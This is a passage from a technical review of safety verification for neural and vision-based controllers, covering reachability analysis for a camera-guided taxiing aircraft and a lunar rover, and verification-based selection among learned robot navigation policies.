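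Lin and colleagues then fix the coverage at 0.997, compute the safety value of the starting state for many pairs of gains, and map the results with a on one axis and b on the other. The original pair has a negative safety value and fails, but a region of other pairs has positive values. They pick one pair from this region and simulate it under the worst errors for that pair, and the aircraft stays on the runway.

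They also examine two pairs that fail. In one, the offset gain is so high that the aircraft corrects too sharply when the camera's estimate of the offset is wrong, and it runs off the runway. In the spring picture, a higher offset gain makes the spring stiffer without adding damping, so the aircraft begins to swing from side to side. If a changes to −0.05 and b stays at −0.44, errors that reverse with each swing, about every 7 s, push the aircraft one and a half times as far as constant errors of the same size. That figure holds for small angles. Near the edges of the runway, the swings are too wide for the approximation, so a designer needs the grid computation.

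In the other failing pair, the gain on the heading is too high, so the controller responds much more strongly to the aircraft's heading than to its position. If the camera reports a heading that is wrong by 0.1 radians (5.7°), the aircraft holds a course 5.7° off while appearing to be aligned. It drifts sideways at half a metre per second and would reach the edge in 20 s if the offset term were negligible.

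The two failures limit the gains relative to each other. The offset gain can't grow much unless the heading gain grows too, because the heading term supplies the damping. Raising both makes the aircraft safer against constant errors only if the offset gain grows by the larger factor, since the effect of the heading error is proportional to b/a. For example, quadrupling a and doubling b halves that ratio and leaves the motion as well damped as before. The table compares three pairs of gains for invented error bounds of 6 m and 0.13 radians (7.4°), using the small-angle approximation over 20 s.

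| Offset gain a | Heading gain b | Largest offset from constant errors | Wheel angle caused by an error of half a metre and one degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.013 (original) | −0.44 (original) | 10.4 m, fails | 0.8° |
| −0.013 | −0.88 | 11.6 m, fails | 1.3° |
| −0.04 | −0.8 | 8.6 m, passes | 1.9° |

No pair of gains can do better than 6 m for long, because a controller that steers by the camera alone cannot detect or correct a constant offset error. If ē₁ were 10 m or more, no gains would work over a long enough run, just as no braking threshold could stop the car within half a metre of the wall.

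### A verdict that turns on 0.0002

The original gains pass at a coverage of 0.9968 and fail at 0.997, a difference of one image in a test set of 5,000. Someone who had chosen a coverage of 0.995 would have kept the original gains and had no reason to compute the map.

How much the error bounds grow between the two levels depends on the rarest errors. Lin and colleagues plot the bounds against coverage but don't list their values. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the bounds would grow by about 0.7%. On a worst-case offset of 10 m, that is 7 cm, a third of the distance between neighbouring grid points. If the distribution had a much heavier tail, so that halving the share of errors outside the bound doubled the bound, the growth would be 7%, or about 70 cm. A few extreme images could also make the bound jump. Unless that happened, the original controller fails only narrowly at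 0.997, and the change from safe to unsafe has more to do with where the threshold lies than with the controller.

The map partly answers this objection to pass-or-fail verdicts by giving each pair of gains a safety value, which distinguishes a pair just below zero from one that misses by metres. The highest coverage at which each pair still passes would also help, but Lin and colleagues give it only for the original gains. With that figure for every pair, a designer could rank the candidates without first choosing a coverage level, and could see whether the safer gains pass up to 0.998 or up to 0.9999.

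Coverage is also a share of images, and one run contains many images, so a level of 0.997 is by itself a poor guide to the chance of completing a run safely.

### What the safer gains cost

Lin and colleagues rank the gains by safety value and report no nominal performance for the pair they pick, so we don't know how the added safety affects performance. Testing the gains with perfect sensing from the same starting state would not show this, because the aircraft starts on the centreline and points along it. Every pair of gains would keep the wheel straight and the aircraft on the line, including pairs that fail at the smallest sensing error.

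In the table, an ordinary camera error of half a metre and one degree turns the wheel by 0.8° with the original gains and by 1.9° with the pair that passes. If the network's errors vary from one image to the next, the wheel therefore moves more than twice as much with the passing pair, which wears the steering and is unpleasant for the passengers. If the errors are steady, the passing pair is better in ordinary use too, because the aircraft settles 0.85 m from the centreline instead of 1.1 m. So the safer gains may make ordinary steering much worse or no worse, depending on how quickly the errors fluctuate, and a designer could find out with a few simulated runs.

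Another weakness of selecting by safety value alone is that it favours ever sharper steering. For constant errors and small angles, the worst-case offset moves closer to ē₁ each time the offset gain is quadrupled and the heading gain doubled. The turn-rate formula doesn't limit how far or how fast the nose wheel can turn, though a real wheel has both limits. The car that brakes as soon as the wall comes into view is another example of this problem. A limit on wheel movement, or a rule that picks the gentlest steering among the gain pairs that pass, would prevent it. Lin and colleagues let the designer choose the safety objective, but their taxiing study uses only the margin at the starting state.

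### Errors that depend on the image

The worst-case analysis allows any error within the bound at any moment. A real camera network returns nearly the same estimate for the same image, and its errors may never follow the worst sequence. For the original gains, that sequence requires both errors to stay at their limits, in matching directions, for most of 20 s while the aircraft taxis past 100 m of changing scenery. For gains that make the aircraft swing, the errors would have to reverse direction in time with the swings.

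The analysis is therefore conservative, possibly more so for some gains than for others. Suppose the network tends to misjudge the offset in one direction for long stretches but never alternates. A pair with a high offset gain would then be safer than its safety value indicates, while the original pair's value would be about right. Gains that rank lower on the map could therefore be the better choice for this camera.

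Chakraborty and Bansal examined the errors the network actually makes. They rendered the camera image at every point of a grid of the same size, ran the network on each image, and computed the backward reachable tube from the resulting commands. The analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. They estimated that simulating a run from every grid point would take 67.5 days.

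The tube was larger than it would be with perfect sensing, especially near the edges of the runway. When an aircraft near the edge points away from the centreline, its camera captures little of the runway and the network's errors are unusually large. The tube was also lopsided, with more unsafe starting states on the right-hand side, where the camera has a narrower view of the runway because it is mounted on the right wing.

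One failure shows that errors can persist in a harmful direction. From some states about 110 m along the runway, the network mistook a painted strip at the side for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it and off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same state. It also succeeded at night, because the strip was too dark for the network to detect. Near the left edge, 190 m along, darkness had the opposite effect. The aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night, because the network could barely detect the centreline. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find the painted-strip failure once.

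These findings make the worst case seem less far-fetched, and they also reveal a gap in the bounds. Lin and colleagues use the same two bounds everywhere on the runway. Nothing in their model then depends on the position y, so the safety value is the same at 110 m as at 190 m, and a grid over offset and heading alone would have been enough. But the 0.3% of errors outside the bounds may not be spread evenly. If many of them occur in images taken near the edge, an aircraft that drifts there would be exposed to them in image after image, where it has the least room for error. The same bounds can therefore be too wide in the middle of the runway and too narrow near the edge.

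An analysis that uses the real network covers only the lighting and scenery that the simulator rendered, so the morning tube misses failures that occur only at night. An error bound covers errors from any cause, including fog or a dirty lens, as long as they stay within the bound. A designer could combine the two analyses with little extra work. The network's estimates at the grid points do not depend on the gains, so the designer could render the images once, reuse the estimates for every pair of gains, and see which of the pairs that pass the worst-case test also handle the network's actual mistakes.

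Changing the gains also does not correct the network's mistakes. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) takes the images that lead to failure and uses them to refine the vision-based controller before deployment, or to add a module that takes over when such images appear. This is the more direct remedy for the painted strip, because no choice of a and b makes the network better at identifying which of two white lines is the centreline.

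## A lunar rover navigating in the dark: comparing controllers and timing the headlights

In their second study, Lin and colleagues verify a neural network that steers a simulated lunar rover around obstacles, and compare it with the controller it was trained to imitate. The taxiing aircraft's steering law was simple enough for a formula to give the worst sensing error at every grid point, but there is no such formula for a neural network. The rover's sensing error also grows with time, so the designer has to decide both which controller to use and when the rover should use energy to improve its sensing.

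### An error bound that grows

The study's scenario is based on Endurance, a NASA concept for a rover that would drive long distances during the lunar night. The rover tracks its position by visual odometry, which estimates how far the rover has moved and turned from successive camera images. The position estimate drifts in the dark. Headlights correct the drift but use a lot of energy.

The rover drives at 1 m/s, follows the same equations of motion as the aircraft, and fails if it hits an obstacle. If t′ is the number of seconds since the lights were last on, the error bound is 0.1t′ m for each of the two position coordinates and 0.02t′ radians for the heading. Switching on the lights resets all three bounds to zero. After 5 s in the dark, the longest time in the analysis, the rover's estimate may be wrong by up to half a metre in each coordinate and 5.7° in heading.

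The steady growth and the reset are both modelling assumptions, and the growth can't stay linear for ever. If the rover adds up its motion along its estimated heading, a heading error that grows by 0.02 radians per second shifts the position estimate sideways by about 0.01t′² m. This shift is 0.25 m after 5 s, which is within the bound, but after 10 s it reaches the full 1 m that the bound allows, and it exceeds the bound after that.

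Resetting the error to zero is optimistic for a rover that navigates by map. *ShadowNav* (2023) proposes that a rover locate itself in darkness by matching craters in its stereo images to an orbital map, with a target error below 10 m. A later *ShadowNav* paper (Atha, 2024) notes that most current rovers depend on people on Earth to correct their drift. An error near zero is more plausible when a rover measures its distance to a rock lit by its headlights.

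### Bounding the commands of a neural network

For a given true state and time in the dark, the estimate can lie anywhere in a box around the true state. Lin and colleagues use the program α,β-CROWN to compute lower and upper limits on the network's command that hold for every estimate in the box. The reachability computation uses these limits in place of the network, and assumes that at each moment the rover receives the most dangerous command between them. Because the command is a turn rate, the most dangerous one is always one of the two limits. The analysis remains sound, but wide limits make it conservative.

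The limits come from enclosing each unit of the network between straight lines. A common kind of unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). For example, a toy network might have two such units, which both compute max(0, e) from a sensing error e between −1 and 1. The command is the difference between their outputs, so it is always zero. But a program that records only the range of each unit, 0 to 1, calculates that the command lies between −1 and 1.

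Straight lines give tighter limits because they depend on e. On this range, max(0, e) lies between αe and (e + 1)/2 for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, the upper line of one unit minus the lower line of the other is 1/2, so the command lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The α in the program's name refers to the choice of these slopes. The β refers to splitting a unit's range and treating e ≥ 0 and e ≤ 0 as separate cases. Both units are exactly linear in each case, so the limits shrink to zero. A large network has too many units to split them all, so its limits usually stay wider than necessary.

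Lin and colleagues computed limits for 100 values of each of the three state variables at 100 points in time, or 100 million combinations. This took about half an hour on a graphics card, and the reachability computation took another 20 seconds. At that rate, checking 900 networks would take nearly 19 days, compared with half an hour for 900 pairs of the aircraft's steering gains.

### The planner and its imitator

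The network learned from a model predictive controller, or MPC, which uses a model of the rover to plan a short series of moves, carries out the first and then plans again. Lin and colleagues store the MPC's commands on a grid, so the computer can find the exact range of commands by looking up every entry in the box of possible estimates. With perfect sensing, the network steered the rover around the obstacles to its goal, so that test alone would have given little reason to reject it.

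In the dark, the network's backward reachable tube was larger than the MPC's at every horizon. Lin and colleagues say this is because the network doesn't copy the MPC perfectly and because the limits from α,β-CROWN are loose. Loose limits are a weakness of the analysis rather than the network, so a state that lies in the network's tube but outside the MPC's may be unsafe for the network, or the program may have failed to prove it safe.

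A ranking of controllers can depend on the verification tool. ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. In one problem, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and the tools check two networks, one with ordinary training and one trained to be robust. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that JuliaReach verified only the robust network. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified both, though CORA took 412 s for the ordinary network and about 2 s for the robust one. A designer who had only JuliaReach would have rejected a controller that the other two tools proved safe.

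That rejection is defensible because nobody should rely on a safety property they can't demonstrate, but the designer would want to know whether to retrain the network or give the analysis more computing time. A quick check is to run the network on a few hundred estimates from the same box and compare the range of its commands with the proven limits. If the two nearly agree, the limits are tight and the network's own behavior explains the rejection. A run that ends in a collision would prove that the network is unsafe from that starting state. The analysis produces such runs directly for the MPC, because some allowed error causes the command at each limit, but for the network there may be no such error.

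### How long the rover can stay dark

With the lights always on, the sensing error is zero and the rover is unsafe only in the zero-error tube, the set of states from which the controller hits an obstacle even with perfect sensing. Outside this tube, switching on the lights keeps the rover safe.

Lin and colleagues use this to decide when the rover should switch on its headlights. They treat the zero-error tube as the failure set and run the analysis again with the growing error bound. For each state, this gives the earliest time at which some sequence of errors could drive the rover into the tube. The rover can drive with its headlights off until then. It is still outside the tube when it switches them on, which returns the error to zero and gives the rover a new time limit based on its new position.

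Suppose the rover drives down the middle of a straight passage and the zero-error tube begins 0.4 m to either side. The controller keeps the estimated position in the middle, so the true offset can be as large as the sensing error. If we ignore the heading error and any delay in steering, the offset can reach 0.4 m after 4 s, so the lights have to come on by then. In a wider passage, where the tube begins 0.5 m from the middle, the rover could wait 5 s.

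The allowance depends on the true state, which the rover can measure exactly only while its lights are on. It can look up its allowance at that moment and start a timer. If the lights left an error of 10 cm, the rover would have to use the shortest allowance of any state within 10 cm of its estimate, which might be zero close to an obstacle. For a long drive, the guarantee also requires a zero-error tube that has stopped growing as the time horizon increases. Otherwise, a rover just outside a tube computed for 5 s might collide in the sixth second.

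In simulation, Lin and colleagues started the rover from the same states that had led to collisions in the dark. With the headlight rule, it stayed safe under the worst errors and still drove for long stretches without lights. The lights came on slightly earlier with the network than with the MPC. Comparing when the lights come on is more useful than comparing the sizes of the two tubes, because the designer can weigh the extra lighting against any savings from the network, such as less computation. The difference in timing partly reflects how loose the limits are, so some of the extra lighting may be unnecessary.

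The rule keeps the headlights off for as long as it can each time, which may not minimize total energy use. In the worst case, the timer runs out just as the rover reaches the edge of the zero-error tube. The next allowance of time in the dark is then close to zero, and the rover has to keep the lights on until it has steered away from the edge. Switching them on a second earlier might have avoided this.

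### What random runs miss

Lin and colleagues tested the MPC with 10,000 random runs from each starting state and missed many unsafe states. That is a large sample, since a grid of a million states needs 10 billion runs. But most of the time, random errors largely cancel out. If a simulation draws new errors ten times a second for 5 s, the chance that all 50 errors in one coordinate push the rover to the left is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

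This makes random sampling easy to beat, and Lin and colleagues themselves call it naive. Odometry drift builds up gradually, so an error to the left is likely to be followed by another. A tester who drew one constant rate of drift for each run would probably find more collisions with far fewer runs, and the guided searches that Corso and colleagues survey would be stronger still. The worst-case analysis is unrealistically pessimistic, because it allows the error to jump instantly from half a metre left to half a metre right, which drift can't do. Some of the states that only verification found to be unsafe may therefore be safe for a rover whose errors change slowly.

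### The comparison with NNV

Most earlier verification tools for neural controllers follow a whole set of states through time. Lin and colleagues compare their method with one such tool, NNV 2.0. As *NNV* (2020) describes, the tool uses one kind of geometric shape to bound the network's output and another to follow the vehicle's nonlinear motion. In the comparison, it worked backwards in time from a single round obstacle of radius 1 m to find the states that lead to it. Both methods analysed the same network, which had two hidden layers of 128 units, under the same fixed error bounds of 0.5 m and 0.1 radians.

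Each state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, so the table gives volumes in square metres times radians. The last column gives an upper bound on the unsafe volume that follows from the rover's speed alone and holds for any controller. A rover that drives at 1 m/s can hit the obstacle within T seconds only if it starts within 1 + T metres of the obstacle's centre, so the unsafe volume is at most π(1 + T)² × 2π.

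| Horizon T | Lin and colleagues | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Limit from speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 44.4 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 79.0 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 123.4 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 177.7 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 241.8 |

Lin and colleagues explain the gap by the *wrapping effect*. After every time step, their set-up of NNV encloses the set of states in an upright box, and the next step starts from the whole box, including corners that no real run can reach. For example, if a motion rotates an upright square by 45°, the smallest upright box around the result has twice the square's area. If the tool instead makes 45 turns of 1° and draws a new box after each, the area grows by a factor of about 4.7, although the square never changes size. Shorter time steps make the problem worse here. A grid avoids it because the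 computer stores a value at each point and never has to describe the shape of the unsafe set.

The ratio in the table rises with the horizon largely because the obstacle's share of the total shrinks, though Lin and colleagues take the rise as a sign of accumulating error. Both volumes include the obstacle itself, which accounts for 19.7 of each. Without it, the ratio is about 4.1 at half a second and 3.6 at two and a half seconds.

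In every row, the NNV volume is also larger than the limit from speed alone, which comes from ignoring the controller and ruling out every starting point within 1 + T metres. This suggests that the comparison used NNV in an unusually loose configuration. Lin and colleagues also tried a tighter one, which skipped the boxes and followed each piece of the set separately. At 1 s its volume was still 2.04 times their own method's, and beyond that there were too many pieces to handle.

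Other tools of this kind compute tighter bounds. In the 2025 competition (reported by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues), NNV was too conservative to decide several problems that JuliaReach verified, including a double pendulum and the attitude control of a rigid body. For a single pendulum, NNV had to divide the starting states into 1,400 regions, while JuliaReach needed 12. The factor of two to three in the table therefore applies to NNV 2.0 as Lin and colleagues ran it, and not necessarily to other tools. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a probabilistic mode to the tool for problems where a strict proof is infeasible.

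### More than three dimensions

A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million points for the rover's three state variables. With six state variables, it would have 10¹² points, and a single copy would take up 4 terabytes at four bytes per value. A drone model with position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates has twelve state variables.

Tools that follow sets of states can handle a drone with twelve state variables. Sasaki and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, CORA verified a neural controller for such a drone in 33 s. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour, after splitting the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of starting values was a hundred times narrower in each direction. These tools also solve a smaller problem than the grid computation, because they follow only a single small set of starting states. The headlight rule needs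 results for every state, which the grid computation provides all at once.

The competition also leaves out sensing error by giving its controllers the true state. Even with this simplification, the networks have no more than a thousand neurons. The number of state variables is only part of the difficulty. A spacecraft docking problem with four state variables and fairly simple motion remained unsolved in 2026, as in earlier years, because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. CORA's set of possible states grew explosively, although simulated runs appeared stable.

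These tools are conservative, but they can enclose their own numerical errors. JuliaReach, for example, calculates with intervals, so the true result lies inside the computed one. The grid method has no such safeguard. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, point out that it is hard to predict how fine a grid has to be, and that kinks in the value function cause errors even with accurate numerical schemes. The rover's grid points lie 20 cm apart along the longer side of the area, twice the position error allowed after 1 s in the dark (10 cm). The method is sound in theory, but because of numerical error, a state just outside the computed tube could still be unsafe.

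The rover's equations also approximate the controller as reacting continuously. In the competition, immrax made the same simplification and found that the controller for a single pendulum violates its specification. The other three tools held each command for a twentieth of a second, as the problem prescribes, and verified that the same controller meets the specification.

*DeepReach* (2020) avoids the grid by training a neural network to represent the value function. Training reduces the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the reachability equation, at randomly chosen states and times. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, even though they affect safety differently. A positive residual pushes the learned value above the true one, so an unsafe state may appear safe, whereas a negative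 residual only makes the analysis more cautious. The slopes of the value function also determine which command or error is worst, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) notes that these slopes are hard to learn in problems with many dimensions or sharp kinks.

Givens and colleagues train the network to keep the residual at least ε below zero. They prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem is never above the true safety value, and at most ε times the remaining time below it. With ε = 0.02 m/s and 5 s to go, the computed margin is at most 10 cm smaller than the true one. On systems with up to 13 state variables, their method labelled fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach did, and led to fewer collisions. But a trained network only approximates the exact solution. Certifying it requires knowing the largest violation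 over all states and times, which a finite sample can establish only with some probability. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) likewise treats a learned safe set as a candidate, and uses conformal prediction to limit the share of unsafe states in it.

Solanki and colleagues give a strict proof of a bound on the error in the learned value. A solver searches the whole range of states and times for a point where the residual exceeds a chosen limit. If it finds one, they train the network further around that point and search again. Once the solver proves that no such point exists, the error is at most the error at the final time plus the residual limit multiplied by the remaining time. Their worked example has two state variables, one fewer than the rover.

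## Learned navigation policies: verification as a way to choose among them

The rover study compared two controllers, but designers who train neural controllers by trial and error, or *reinforcement learning*, may have hundreds to choose from. Each training run starts from different random numbers and produces a different network. During training, the robot earns a numerical reward for good moves and a penalty for bad ones, and the algorithm adjusts the network to collect more reward. Many of the resulting controllers, called *policies*, score almost equally well, so nominal performance gives little reason to prefer one.

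*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) uses verification to choose among 780 learned navigation policies. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven training methods by how safe their policies' commands remain when sensor readings are slightly wrong. The policies in both studies steer small robots by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams.

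### A pool of equally good policies

In the first study, a small research robot called a Turtlebot 3 has to reach a target without a map. Seven lidar beams, 30° apart, cover the half-circle in front of it and measure distances of up to 1 m. The policy receives these seven readings and the direction and distance of the target. It scores three actions (moving 5 cm forward, turning 30° left on the spot, and turning 30° right on the spot), and the robot takes the one with the highest score.

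Amir and colleagues trained policies with three algorithms. DDQN learns to predict the reward each action will bring, Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, and PPO combines the two ideas and limits how much the policy can change in one update. They kept 260 policies from each algorithm, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training.

They then put a series of queries to Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks. A query consists of a network, a precondition that limits its inputs, and a postcondition that describes an unwanted output. Marabou searches for an input that meets both conditions. If it finds one, it returns SAT (for "satisfiable") and the input as a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, it returns UNSAT.

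Suppose a toy policy moves forward whenever 2d + 0.5g is greater than 0.6, where d is the distance to an obstacle ahead and g is the distance to the target. The precondition limits d to 0.135–0.185 and g to 0.2–1. With a nearby target, g = 0.2, the sum is at most 0.47 and the robot turns away. With a distant one, g = 1, the sum can reach 0.87 and the robot moves forward, so the query is satisfiable (SAT). Tests with only nearby targets would miss this problem. Because the sum is linear, checking one corner of the allowed range is enough. The real policies have 32 units of the form max(0, z), each with two linear cases, so in principle there are 2³² combinations, though Marabou can rule out most of them in groups.

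### Three collisions and three loops

The collision queries describe a robot that has an obstacle right in front of it and room to turn, but moves forward anyway. In the query for a forward collision, the middle beam reads between 13.5 and 18.5 cm and the other six read at least 20 cm. The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, whose body takes up the first 13.5 cm, so a 5 cm step from 18.5 cm or less ends in contact. The queries for left and right collisions are the same, except that the short reading comes from the beam 30° to that side.

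The other three queries check for loops in which the robot turns forever. In an alternating loop, it turns right, then left, and is back where it started. A deterministic policy then receives the same readings and repeats the two turns. In a left or right cycle, the robot completes a full circle by making twelve turns in the same direction.

A query about several steps must keep the readings consistent from step to step, since an obstacle can't vanish between steps. Amir and colleagues do this by making the angle between beams equal to the turning angle. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so six of the seven readings carry over and only one is new. The query for a full circle still needs twelve copies of the network, with 384 units in total. Collision queries usually took seconds and full-circle queries hours.

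The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm violated each property, with undecided queries in brackets.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Left collision | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Right collision | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Left cycle | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Right cycle | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

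Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property. PPO had trained 24 of the remaining 28, and Reinforce the other four. The loop queries eliminated 26 of the 28, leaving two PPO policies. About 29% of the full-circle queries remained undecided, mostly because they reached the 12-hour limit. This didn't affect the selection, because each of the 778 rejected policies had a proven violation of some property.

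Choosing policies this way requires a large pool. Two of the 260 PPO policies survived, and at that rate a pool of 100 would contain fewer than one survivor on average. Training for longer doesn't reliably help, because policies can lose a property they had already learned. Amir and colleagues saved each policy at five stages of training and found 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO in which an earlier version avoided full circles and a later one did not.

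The loop results depend on how the policies chose actions. Reinforce and PPO normally sample actions from the probabilities they produce, but for the comparison Amir and colleagues had them always take the highest-scoring action. With sampling, a robot would eventually break out of most loops, so some of the 26 policies may have been usable in their original form. Sampling would also occasionally send a robot forward into an obstacle, and the queries cannot measure how often.

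### Choosing between the two survivors

A policy that never moves forward would pass all three collision queries. Amir and colleagues therefore measured how cautious the two remaining policies are. They used Marabou to check whether each policy could ever move forward with an obstacle straight ahead at a given distance and enough room everywhere else. They then used binary search to find the shortest distance at which it could, to within a centimetre.

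The less cautious policy can move forward when the obstacle is just over 42 cm away, while the more cautious one never does so when the obstacle is closer than 88 cm. With the more cautious policy, a robot heading straight for a target 50 cm in front of a wall would stop about 38 cm short of the target. Amir and colleagues prefer the less cautious policy because it can take shorter paths and save energy. The same selection rule was used for the braking car.

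### Gradient attacks as a cheaper check

A gradient attack looks for the same violations but does not try to prove that there are none. It starts from one input and repeatedly adjusts every number in it slightly, in the direction that raises the wrong action's score. Amir and colleagues ran the Basic Iterative Method, a common attack of this type, on all the policies. It found 1,421 collision violations, compared with 2,126 for verification.

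The violations that the attack missed would have distorted the choice of training algorithm. The attack found 405 violations for DDQN and 671 for Reinforce, which makes DDQN look much safer. Verification found 765 for DDQN and 761 for Reinforce, so the two are almost equally unsafe. An attack can be better at finding faults in one kind of network than in another, so a designer who relies on it may choose the policies whose faults are hardest to find.

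However, the attack was weak. It started only from the middle of the allowed range and took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could change each input by at most 0.4. Because the target's direction is scaled from 0 to 1, the attack could not reach a fifth of the possible directions. Repeating it from many random starting points would probably narrow the gap, but collision queries on networks this small are fast enough that a designer hardly needs the attack.

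### What a passed query proves

Amir and colleagues ran rejected policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that they collided or got stuck in loops as predicted, so the counterexamples correspond to real failures. The team doesn't report how often the two surviving policies failed compared with the rejected ones, so the experiment doesn't establish how much safer the selection made the robot.

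The proofs for the survivors are also weaker than UNSAT suggests, because a query counts a violation only if the wrong action wins by a set margin. For the collision queries, Amir and colleagues chose a margin larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores in sampled runs. A policy that passes could therefore still choose to drive into an obstacle, as long as its preference for moving forward stays below that margin. This makes 752 a lower bound on the number of policies that can collide. Rerunning the three collision queries on the two survivors with a margin of zero would take little computation and would settle whether they can collide.

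Each collision query also covers only one decision in one kind of situation. Suppose the robot drives straight at a flat wall and is 21 cm away. This is outside the range of all three queries, so a policy that passes them may still move forward, to 16 cm. The middle beam now reads 16 cm, and the two beams beside it, which meet the wall at an angle, read 18.5 cm. Each query allows only one reading below 20 cm, so none of them covers this situation either. The policy may move forward again and hit the wall. (For the two survivors, the caution measurements probably rule this out, because neither moves towards an obstacle straight ahead from within 42 cm.)

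Some obstacles never appear in the readings. At a distance of 18.5 cm, neighbouring beams are almost 10 cm apart, so a chair leg can stand between them in the robot's path without either beam hitting it.

The queries set no error bound on the lidar. Each covers a range of readings that can include many wrong ones, but a reading that is too long may fall outside the range. If the lidar reports 20 cm when the true distance is 18 cm, the collision query does not apply. A designer could allow for this by raising the upper limit for the short reading from 18.5 to 20.5 cm, as Mitsch and colleagues add the position error to the distance their robot keeps.

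Single-step queries can guarantee the safety of a whole run if they cover every situation in which a collision could begin. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid task where this is possible. The policy receives its position with an error of up to half a cell in each direction, and four sensors indicate which neighbouring cells contain obstacles. Every move has a known result, so a policy never collides if it never moves towards a detected obstacle for any position error within the bound.

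Corsi and colleagues tested 25 policies on this task for about 120,000 moves each and observed no collisions, but verification found violations for all five random seeds used to train the policies. The violations made up between 0.05% and 0.09% of the inputs. When the policies were started near these inputs, they collided in roughly 1% to 2% of runs. The result supports verification over sampled testing, but it also suggests that a yes-or-no verdict can be too strict, because the policies seem to encounter the dangerous inputs very rarely. The size of the violating region, called the *adversarial rate*, at least lets a designer rank policies when all of them fail verification.

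### Bounding the commands under a small sensing error

He and colleagues start from a stated error bound. Their policies steer a simulated TurtleBot3 through a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. Each policy outputs a forward speed and a turn rate instead of choosing among fixed moves. During training, the policy loses one point for every step within 0.5 m of an obstacle, and coming within 0.4 m counts as a collision.

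Their own method, VIA, trains a policy to reach its goal while keeping the average cost of its worst runs low. This average is called *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR). Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every run, and another has a cost of 10 in one run out of ten and zero in the rest. Both have an average cost of 1, but the average over the worst tenth of runs is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

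After training, a program called POLAR computes which commands the policy could give if each input were off by up to 0.01. It represents each value inside the network as a polynomial in the input errors plus an interval that covers the approximation error. For example, if the speed is 0.3 + 0.02z, give or take 0.001, and the error variable z lies between −1 and 1, then the speed lies between 0.279 and 0.321. Like the straight lines in α,β-CROWN, the polynomial gives tighter bounds than simple ranges would. He and colleagues chose 0.01 to match the noise scale used in training rather than deriving it from measured lidar errors, which could be larger.

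They then check each state along a recorded run. They take the lowest, middle and highest values from the ranges of speed and turn rate, which makes nine combinations, and simulate the robot's motion under each one until the next command. The state counts as safe if the robot keeps more than 0.4 m from every obstacle in all nine cases. The *safety rate* is the share of visited states that are safe.

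He and colleagues say that only the bounds on the commands are guaranteed and that the collision check is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". The check tests nine sampled commands, so it could miss a collision caused by a command between them. This is a minor weakness here because the ranges are narrow, averaging 0.019 m/s for speed and 0.087 rad/s for turn rate. If the robot received a new command every tenth of a second, the extreme commands would differ by about 2 mm in distance and half a degree in heading. The more important limitation is that the check covers only one command ahead.

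### Does the safety rate reveal hidden risk?

The table compares the seven training methods. TD3 and TD7 ignore the safety cost, SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit its average, and the last three limit its worst cases. All figures except cost are percentages, and the numbers after ± are the spread across training seeds.

| Method | Successful runs | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate in successful runs | Safety rate in collision runs | Overall safety rate |
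|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 76.7 | 15.0 ± 7.6 | – | 98.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 ± 0.8 |
| TD7 | 78.0 | 12.0 ± 7.5 | – | 97.3 | 84.7 | 95.1 ± 1.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0 | 36.0 ± 4.9 | 3.52 ± 6.42 | 97.4 | 86.4 | 94.3 ± 2.5 |
| RCPO | 90.0 | 4.0 ± 4.9 | 1.17 ± 1.46 | 98.5 | 91.7 | 97.4 ± 0.3 |
| WCSAC | 88.0 | 12.0 ± 7.5 | 1.79 ± 4.29 | 97.5 | 88.1 | 95.6 ± 1.7 |
| CVaR-CPO | 76.0 | 24.0 ± 4.9 | 3.22 ± 3.16 | 96.5 | 87.2 | 94.1 ± 1.5 |
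| VIA | 98.3 | 1.7 ± 4.9 | 1.52 ± 1.53 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.1 ± 0.6 |

RCPO has the lowest average cost, but VIA has a higher safety rate. He and colleagues conclude that the safety rate reflects risks that average cost does not.

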